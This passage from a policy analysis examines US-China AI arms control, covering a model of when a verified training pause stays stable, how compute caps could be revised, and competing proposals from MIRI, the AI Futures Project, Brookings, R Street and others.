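Halving the window doubles the monitoring required. Gan sets c = 2.5, t = 3.2 and p = 1, which makes the logarithm 0.383. He also assumes that monitoring at rate m lowers each country's payoff by 27 times m. Restraint pays off by only 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept a monitoring rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. Dividing 0.383 by that rate gives a minimum window of 6.89 months.

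| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Payoff from restraint after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Once the payoff after monitoring costs falls below 1, the value of racing, both countries would rather race. This happens after month 18.9.

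The date depends heavily on the assumptions. If the agreement also commits both countries to the same safety research and verifies it, restraint becomes more valuable and lasts until month 25.5. If monitoring costs half as much, restraint lasts until month 31.8. The model stops there because any later cheating couldn't catch up before the pause was due to end. If monitoring costs twice as much, the pause can't begin. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, restraint lasts only until month 10.9, and a two-month delay in restarting has the same effect.

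Rivals with similar computing resources have less time. If a follower was six months behind, had as much compute as the leader, and learned nothing from the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months. In that case, the pause could never start at the baseline cost of monitoring, but it could start at half that cost. This matters for the United States and China because export controls and chip sales affect how similar their computing resources are.

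None of these dates is a forecast for a real agreement. Gan says no evidence guides the values he assigns to national survival and control. The 12-month catch-up time comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes a fixed 12-month window for answering a secret advance by the leader. If that window shrank as compute grew, and 12 months of full-speed progress were enough to win, the date would move to month 12.4.

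The model also makes the debatable assumption that being overtaken at the frozen frontier is a strategic defeat. In Gan's simulation, a leader that waits out the full pause while the follower cheats still reaches the final level of AI first, in month 39.6, so cheating benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

Even successful deterrence leaves a good deal of danger, because at the minimum level of monitoring a country that cheated anyway would have a 68 per cent chance of escaping detection in time. Cutting that chance to 10 per cent at the start of the pause would require monitoring that produces about 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what either country would pay for. A government that worries about an irrational or desperate rival would want far more monitoring than the model requires.

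The direction of the result is more believable than the dates. If computing capacity keeps growing while AI capability stands still, a secret programme has more computing power available each month. Missile makers in the 1980s could not double their output every six months, so a missile freeze that began in 1982 would have been about as hard to break quickly in 1984 as it was at the start.

### Ways to keep a limit current

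In Gan's model, the most direct way to stop the response window from shrinking is to limit the growth of compute as well as its use. If neither country could add chips, a secret programme that started in month 24 would take as long as one that started on the first day. Large new data centres are also easier to see than training runs. But such a limit would seriously harm commercial AI, and a cap on single training runs would still become less restrictive as methods improved.

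#### Thresholds that move

An agreement could instead say how its threshold will change, for example by cutting a training cap to a third each year. That only works if the cuts match the growth in training efficiency. If efficiency actually rose sixfold a year, the cap would permit four times as much effective compute after two years as it did at the start. The two governments could correct the schedule using new measurements, but the best measurements would come from developers' secret methods, and each side would suspect the other of reporting whatever rate suited it. Using public benchmarks to trigger a meeting would be safer than using them to adjust the cap automatically.

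In the 1990s the United States required licences to export computers above a certain speed to countries such as China and Russia. Ordinary commercial machines kept overtaking the threshold, so for civilian buyers it rose from 7 billion theoretical operations a second in 1996 to 190 billion by early 2002. In 1997 Congress made presidents wait 180 days before raising a related threshold, and in 2000 it cut the wait to 60 days. The United States had to raise these thresholds to avoid burdening trade, but governments would have to lower an AI cap to keep it effective, and developers would resist that much more than an increase.

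Some international agreements allow limits to be updated without negotiating a new treaty. Under the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the parties can speed up the phase-out of a listed chemical by an "adjustment", which binds all of them without another round of ratification. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment that each state must ratify. An AI agreement could similarly have a quick procedure for changing the numerical value of a limit and a slower one for changing what is limited.

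#### Short terms and conditions for relaxing the limit

Finke is concerned with the opposite adjustment, when and how states should loosen a compute cap. He distinguishes relaxation conditions, which raise the limit, from termination conditions, which end the agreement, and expects a series of gradual increases. A good condition should track the real danger, be easy to verify, leave states enough freedom and have worked before. No candidate does all of this:

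- A fixed time limit is easy to verify and has plenty of precedent, but nothing guarantees that AI will be safe to develop on that date. Developers who expect the cap to end can also prepare for it by building data centres in advance.
- Progress in safety research and in society's readiness tracks the danger best, but is difficult to define. A council of experts could judge it, though governments might not accept the council's view of the risks.
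- A long period without AI accidents is easy to observe, but somebody who wanted to keep the cap could cause accidents on purpose. It is also weak evidence about the more powerful systems that would follow.

The difficulty appears in one possible technical condition, which would require a developer to produce a capable model that resists a set amount of attack by paid testers. Finke describes a trial in which no tester broke through on all ten test cases in 3,000 hours of combined effort. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

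Finke proposes that states impose the cap first and decide later how to relax it, because nobody can yet write a good condition for relaxing it. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose relaxation conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The governments would have to accept these conditions, and if they couldn't agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. He takes the idea from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose parties committed to research before they had agreed on limits, but he wants limits from the start because AI moves much faster.

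Five years is a short term for an arms control treaty (the 1991 START treaty had 15 years and New START had ten), but it is long for a fixed compute cap. If the same compute achieved three times as much each year, the cap would be 243 times looser by the time the new organisation's first conditions took effect. To hold capability near its starting level, the organisation would need the power to propose reductions every few months, as well as increases at the end of the five years.

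SALT's Standing Consultative Commission is a useful model for a technical body on AI because it didn't depend on SALT II's ratification. But the commission worked with a fixed text. An AI body would also have to recommend new limits regularly, so its staff would need to understand current training methods. If both governments had to approve every change, either could keep an outdated cap in place by refusing.

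#### How much notice to give

Finke would let a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He imagines a country outside the agreement that obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. The members should have time to respond before that country catches up. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, while the fastest plan for a one-gigawatt data centre would take 12 months. If no outside country had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke wouldn't include a right of withdrawal.

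SALT II required six months' notice of withdrawal, which was short compared with the years it took to develop a missile. The fastest data centre took about four months to build, so a state given that much notice could in theory have a new one ready when the other state left. It would need less time if it already had the chips and buildings. But notice helps only against a state that leaves openly, and without a treaty in force, the notice period, like the limit itself, is only politically binding.

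### When speed favours an informal promise

Rapid change is also a good argument against waiting for ratification. New START entered into force ten months after Obama and Medvedev signed it. In ten months, an AI cap would loosen by a factor of 2.5 at a threefold yearly rate and almost 4.5 at a sixfold rate. START I took over three years to enter into force, partly because the Soviet Union collapsed in the meantime. With the same delay, an AI cap loosening threefold a year would be about 40 times looser by the time it entered into force.

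A formal limit can be obsolete by the time it takes effect, unless governments apply the treaty provisionally before ratification or put the limit in a schedule that they can adjust without another vote. Two leaders could revise a politically binding limit in a day if they agreed on the new number.

The form that works better depends on how long a revision takes compared with how quickly the cap loosens. Suppose the two governments would let what the cap allows double before changing it. If what it allows grew 1.8-fold a year, they would have about 14 months, enough to amend a treaty if the amendment moved as quickly as New START did. At threefold a year they would have less than eight months, and at sixfold less than five, so they would need either an informal cap or a formal power to adjust it.

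Informality helps less with the shrinking response window in Gan's model. If a secret programme could overtake the other side in six months, a promise that a leader can drop or reinterpret in an afternoon gives the rival another reason to prepare to race. Each revision also gives leaders a chance to add demands, as Reagan did in 1985. A treaty might reassure the rival about open withdrawal, but it wouldn't give either side more time to respond to a secret one. To gain that time, they would need cheaper monitoring, faster responses or slower growth in compute.

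An informal promise is therefore most attractive when a numerical limit goes out of date quickly and a brief violation would do little harm. The ease of changing a promise becomes a drawback if even a brief violation could be decisive.

American law further reduces the advantage of informality. Because a president probably can't cap private training runs without a statute, Trump or his successor could agree on a new cap with Xi in a day and then wait months for Congress to apply it to American companies. Congress could avoid this delay by letting the president lower the cap within set bounds, or by letting each new cap take effect unless both chambers voted against it within a few weeks. The computer export rules suggest that Congress would want at least some time to review each change.

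## What analysts propose for the United States and China

Some analysts who favor cooperation on AI between Washington and Beijing want a verified halt to dangerous development, while others want officials to share information on safety without making commitments. None of the leading proposals copies the conditional promises that Carter and Brezhnev made in 1980. The proposals rest on some checkable facts and a good deal of expert judgement.

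### A verified halt or delay

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) makes the most demanding proposal. Its founder and its president argued in a 2025 book that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would lead to human extinction if anyone built it with methods like today's. MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Some models that anyone can download already exceed the higher threshold, including DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train.

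The draft would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. MIRI includes this ban because a compute cap limits AI capabilities less as methods improve. A council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members.

MIRI's best argument is that extinction doesn't have to be certain to justify action. Many experts put the chance at around 10 per cent, and regulators of nuclear power and other industries act against risks hundreds of times less likely. But the 10 per cent is expert opinion, and nobody has measured the danger itself. In a 2023 survey of researchers from top AI conferences, 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task, so most gave a lower figure.

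MIRI concedes that its agreement would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead and risking leaks of secrets. It also concedes that governments lack the political will for it. Verification is a harder problem. At the chip speeds assumed earlier, 1,000 chips drawing 1.4 MW could complete a prohibited run in 29 days. Satellites would not find a site that small, so intelligence agencies and police would have to locate AI chips around the world and bring them under monitoring.

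The AI Futures Project, a non-profit headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a rival plan, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. It describes "Plan A", a scenario in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a contributor to the plan calls a joint regulatory regime its "linchpin". Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as basically an arms control deal.

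In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise how the deal would work. Each country would regulate its own companies, and every party could verify what the others were doing. If the deal broke down, the parties would destroy the computing capacity added since it began. Each side could hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres, or the two could build them in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where a rival could destroy them without starting a world war.

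This addresses the weakness Gan found in a long pause, which is that growing stocks of chips make a late breakout faster. A cheater that lost every chip added since the deal began would have far fewer left for a breakout. But a kill switch is also a weapon, whereas SALT II gave Moscow no means of disabling American missile silos. A false alarm or a hacker could destroy data centres worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and a government planning an attack would want to use the switch first.

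The plan's advocates estimate that about 99 per cent of the relevant compute is in large data centres that governments could declare, and that verification equipment would add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new centre. Even if the first estimate is right, the remaining 1 per cent could matter, because in a country with 10 million AI chips it would be 100,000 chips, enough for a run of 10^26 operations in about a month. Kokotajlo's group replies that a covert project could not keep pace with the open ones. That is plausible while the open projects keep advancing, but much less so if they have stopped.

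#### Whether either could start as a promise

Both proposals need domestic law more than they need a ratified treaty. MIRI would stop dangerous research through legal prohibitions, and Plan A requires each government to regulate its own companies. In the United States, Congress could impose these rules and approve the agreement through an ordinary statute. A president acting alone could not halt private training runs, let alone give China an off switch for private data centres.

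MIRI proposes reaching its final agreement in stages, and a president could probably begin the early ones informally, with tighter chip tracking and notices of large training runs. MIRI also estimates that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries halted, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Two years is long enough for a pair of conditional statements to serve as a stopgap while Congress and other governments considered something firmer. But the stopgap would need a much higher threshold than MIRI's 10^24 operations, because neither country could check compliance with that limit from outside.

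### Cooperation without a bargain

A second group of analysts thinks negotiating limits now would be a mistake. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each government would reduce risks because its own security requires it, whatever the other does, and officials would meet to exchange warnings and testing methods. He would treat a binding agreement as a bonus.

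Despite the similar name, Sheehan's idea is nearly the opposite of the parallel statements of 1980. Carter's promise depended on Soviet conduct, while Sheehan wants safety measures that don't depend on what anyone else does. Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander make a similar case in a piece published by Brookings, and would rule out a treaty "or even shared norms" as goals. In their view, Biden and Xi negotiated when and where to announce the policy in the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but each would have followed it anyway.

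The best argument for this approach is that it needs very little trust. Sheehan thinks a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable would be worth giving even to an adversary. He also expects each government to learn from talks whether the other has thought seriously about a danger, which would make both less likely to assume the worst. He doubts that a country would do safety work well if it did so only in return for chips.

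However, a government acting only in its own interest will adopt the easy precautions and skip those that would make it lose the race. Anthropic's abandoned pause pledge illustrates the problem. Sheehan accepts that his approach may not be enough, and it is better understood as preparation for restraint than as restraint itself. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) went further, asking officials to use the September talks to explore slowing development together.

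#### Officials who can deliver

Asia Society attributes much of the difficulty to an "expertise-authority gap". In Washington, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation knows most about testing frontier models, but it can't block a release and depends on voluntary agreements with companies. The White House removed the centre's new head in April 2026 after four days. China's foreign ministry represents the country in AI talks but can't direct the planning, internet or security agencies. The nearest Chinese counterpart to the American centre is a network of institutes that does not test models itself.

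Asia Society expects several layers of cooperation, with technical channels under political oversight and a few narrow confidence-building measures. Cooperation might start with the risk of AI helping people make nuclear or biological weapons, since neither the US nor the Chinese government wants such knowledge to spread. The US Energy Department's nuclear security agency and its laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in secret facilities since 2024.

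The description of the two bureaucracies is largely factual, but the claim that their weakness explains past failure is a judgement based mainly on one meeting, in Geneva in May 2024. Accounts of that meeting differ. Asia Society says generalist diplomats and security officials staffed the channel, while Brookings says the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political officials. If Beijing sent diplomats because it mainly wanted to discuss export controls, better institutions would not have helped much. Institutions can also come after an agreement. Washington and Moscow, for example, created the Standing Consultative Commission only after they had SALT I to administer.

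In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren favour a standing channel modelled on the two countries' military maritime talks. They argue from precedent that such dialogues can last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some benefit. The maritime talks are only a partly encouraging precedent, because China cancelled them in August 2022 after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. An AI channel could likewise close during a crisis, when the two governments would most need it.

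### Red lines or graded risks

Liu Chong directs a centre for technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security. Shortly after the September summit, he argued that AI changes too fast for anyone to draw a clear line between safe and dangerous. He would prefer responses that become stronger as the risk grows, according to 최's *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, a Korean report that credits the South China Morning Post.

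Liu wants governments, companies and researchers to agree first on how much autonomy is dangerous, what behaviour counts as a security incident, and when growing risk should lead developers to slow or stop training. The last item leaves room for restraint, although he gives no numerical threshold. He doesn't ask either country to share its core technology, but he wants American companies to lead in disclosing risks because many of their best models are closed.

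Fixed compute caps loosen quickly, which supports Liu's case for levels that move. But a scale gives governments more to dispute. If American analysts put a Chinese model at level three and Chinese analysts put it at level two, no court or commission could decide who was right. Schelling's conspicuous lines avoid many of these disputes, because a rule such as "no AI decides to launch a nuclear weapon" has no intermediate levels.

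Other Chinese specialists do want red lines. Li Yan, who directs CICIR's institute for technology and cybersecurity, called in September for red lines around high-risk conduct and a system for reporting incidents. The two positions are compatible if the red lines apply to how states use AI and the graded levels apply to models' capabilities.

The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes a more detailed set of red lines. Melanie Sisson of Brookings would let only humans initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategic infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments can't use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. A shared definition would fix the main fault of the Shenzhen pledge. It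 would not let China verify that an American officer had authorised a cyberattack, so these red lines would do more to prevent misunderstandings than to expose breaches.

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping cooperation framework "unrealistic" in May, and Cai Cuihong of Fudan said China would not accept risk assessments or compliance rules that the United States defined alone, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. A scheme like MIRI's would therefore have to give China an equal part in writing the rules.

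### The fear of being cheated

Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council and earlier worked on arms control with Russia, thinks an agreement made now would be impossible to verify and that China would probably break it. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the May 2026 summit, he writes that Beijing cares more about falling behind than about terrorists with AI, and that it will negotiate seriously only once it thinks it can't catch up.

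McGuire would therefore close the gaps in export controls while continuing safety talks. He estimates that this could widen the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24 months. In his view, China would then have reason to accept an agreement in exchange for even "modest constraints" on American AI, and would comply for fear that the United States would use its superior models to catch it cheating. Brookings criticises him for making mutual constraints a goal of the dialogue, but he wants the dialogue to prepare for constraints that would come later.

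McGuire's evidence that the United States has leverage over China is fairly strong. He reports that China will produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms this year, and Chinese companies name export controls as their main obstacle. His view that weakness would lead China to cooperate is a judgement, and nuclear history gives reasons to doubt it. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan while it was behind and accepted SALT limits once it had caught up, and China still refuses nuclear reductions. McGuire also notes that Chinese military strategists see arms control as a way for great powers to protect their advantages, which suggests that a wider gap could make Beijing more resistant. If the United States were two years ahead, it might also see little reason to constrain itself.

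MIRI disputes the idea that Beijing is unwilling. Its *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects official statements in favour of control, including a Chinese ambassador's warning to the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse". Such statements show that officials can support restraint in public without embarrassment. But they are easy to make, and are weaker evidence of willingness than a government's conduct once talks begin.

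The R Street Institute favours talking to China about AI but not signing any agreement. Its *AI Dialogue with China* notes that Japan left the naval limits of 1922 and built without restriction, after its rivals had spent years designing their fleets to comply, and that the Soviet Union secretly broke the Biological Weapons Convention. An outsider could not tell a compliant AI research programme from one that was cheating, so a limit would hold back whichever country honoured it.

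The Soviet case is a finding, and the strongest evidence these analysts offer against relying on a signed agreement. It is weaker evidence of what the United States lost by complying, because the United States had already given up biological weapons on its own. Japan gave two years' notice before leaving the naval treaty, so that treaty's failure had little to do with secret cheating.

R Street's argument also applies to any other restraint. A country that keeps an unsigned promise while its rival secretly breaks it is as badly off as it would be under a treaty. The institute accepts voluntary norms only because it expects them not to constrain anyone. If a government accepted a limit, R Street's reasoning would favour a conditional political promise over a treaty, since a president can drop the promise as soon as he finds a violation.

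### Laws instead of leaders' promises

Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, worries instead that informal promises won't bind future presidents. When Biden met Xi in November 2023, Markey said that nothing Xi told Biden was "binding on the next two presidents, which is why you need laws" (The Washington Times, 2023). He was promoting a bill to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons and wanted Congress to pass it whether or not China agreed to anything.

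He was right about the law, and later events partly support his view, since the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration. But neither Trump nor Xi is known to have disowned the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, and Reagan kept Carter's promise on SALT II for years.

An American statute would not bind China. This matters little for a rule on nuclear launch, because the United States has good reason to follow such a rule even if China does not. But Markey's remedy would work for a cap on training only if the law made the American limit depend on Chinese restraint.

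### What divides them

Much of the disagreement comes from how dangerous these analysts expect AI to be. Suppose an agreement would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by a, but would create a chance b that the rival wins a decisive lead by cheating. If a catastrophe would cost a country C and a rival's victory would cost it R, the agreement is worth having, leaving aside its other costs, when

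aC > bR.

If a is 5 per cent and the two losses are equal, the country should accept up to a 5 per cent chance of successful cheating. If the catastrophe would be ten times worse than the other loss, it should accept up to 50 per cent. Someone who shares MIRI's fears can therefore support an agreement with imperfect checks, while someone who thinks a is close to zero should reject nearly any limit. Current evidence cannot settle the value of a. According to Semafor, critics of Plan A who want faster AI development dismiss the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity.

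A government that believed superintelligence would kill everyone, including its builders, would have no reason to cheat by building it secretly. If both governments believed this, they might keep even an informal promise. If only one believed it, that government would hold back while the other raced, which is the outcome R Street fears.

Whether each side could detect cheating is more open to evidence. The AI Futures Project and R Street seem to contradict each other mostly because they are talking about different things. The AI Futures Project counts large data centres, which are hard to hide, while R Street is concerned with research and the internal details of models, which are easy to hide. The work on verification supports both points. It gives more support to a limit on chips than to MIRI's proposed ban on research, for which inspectors would have to rely heavily on interviews and whistleblowers.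 Trials of monitoring equipment in working data centres could narrow this disagreement within a few years.

Trust that the next government will keep the deal is the hardest kind to test in advance. Plan A would have to survive three American presidential elections before 2040. If each winner had a one-in-four chance of abandoning the deal, it would have a 42 per cent chance of surviving all three. Markey would protect a promise with a statute, while Asia Society would rely on officials and institutions that outlast an administration. Kokotajlo's kill switches would make leaving damaging for any president, but an earlier president would first have to persuade Congress to let China hold them.
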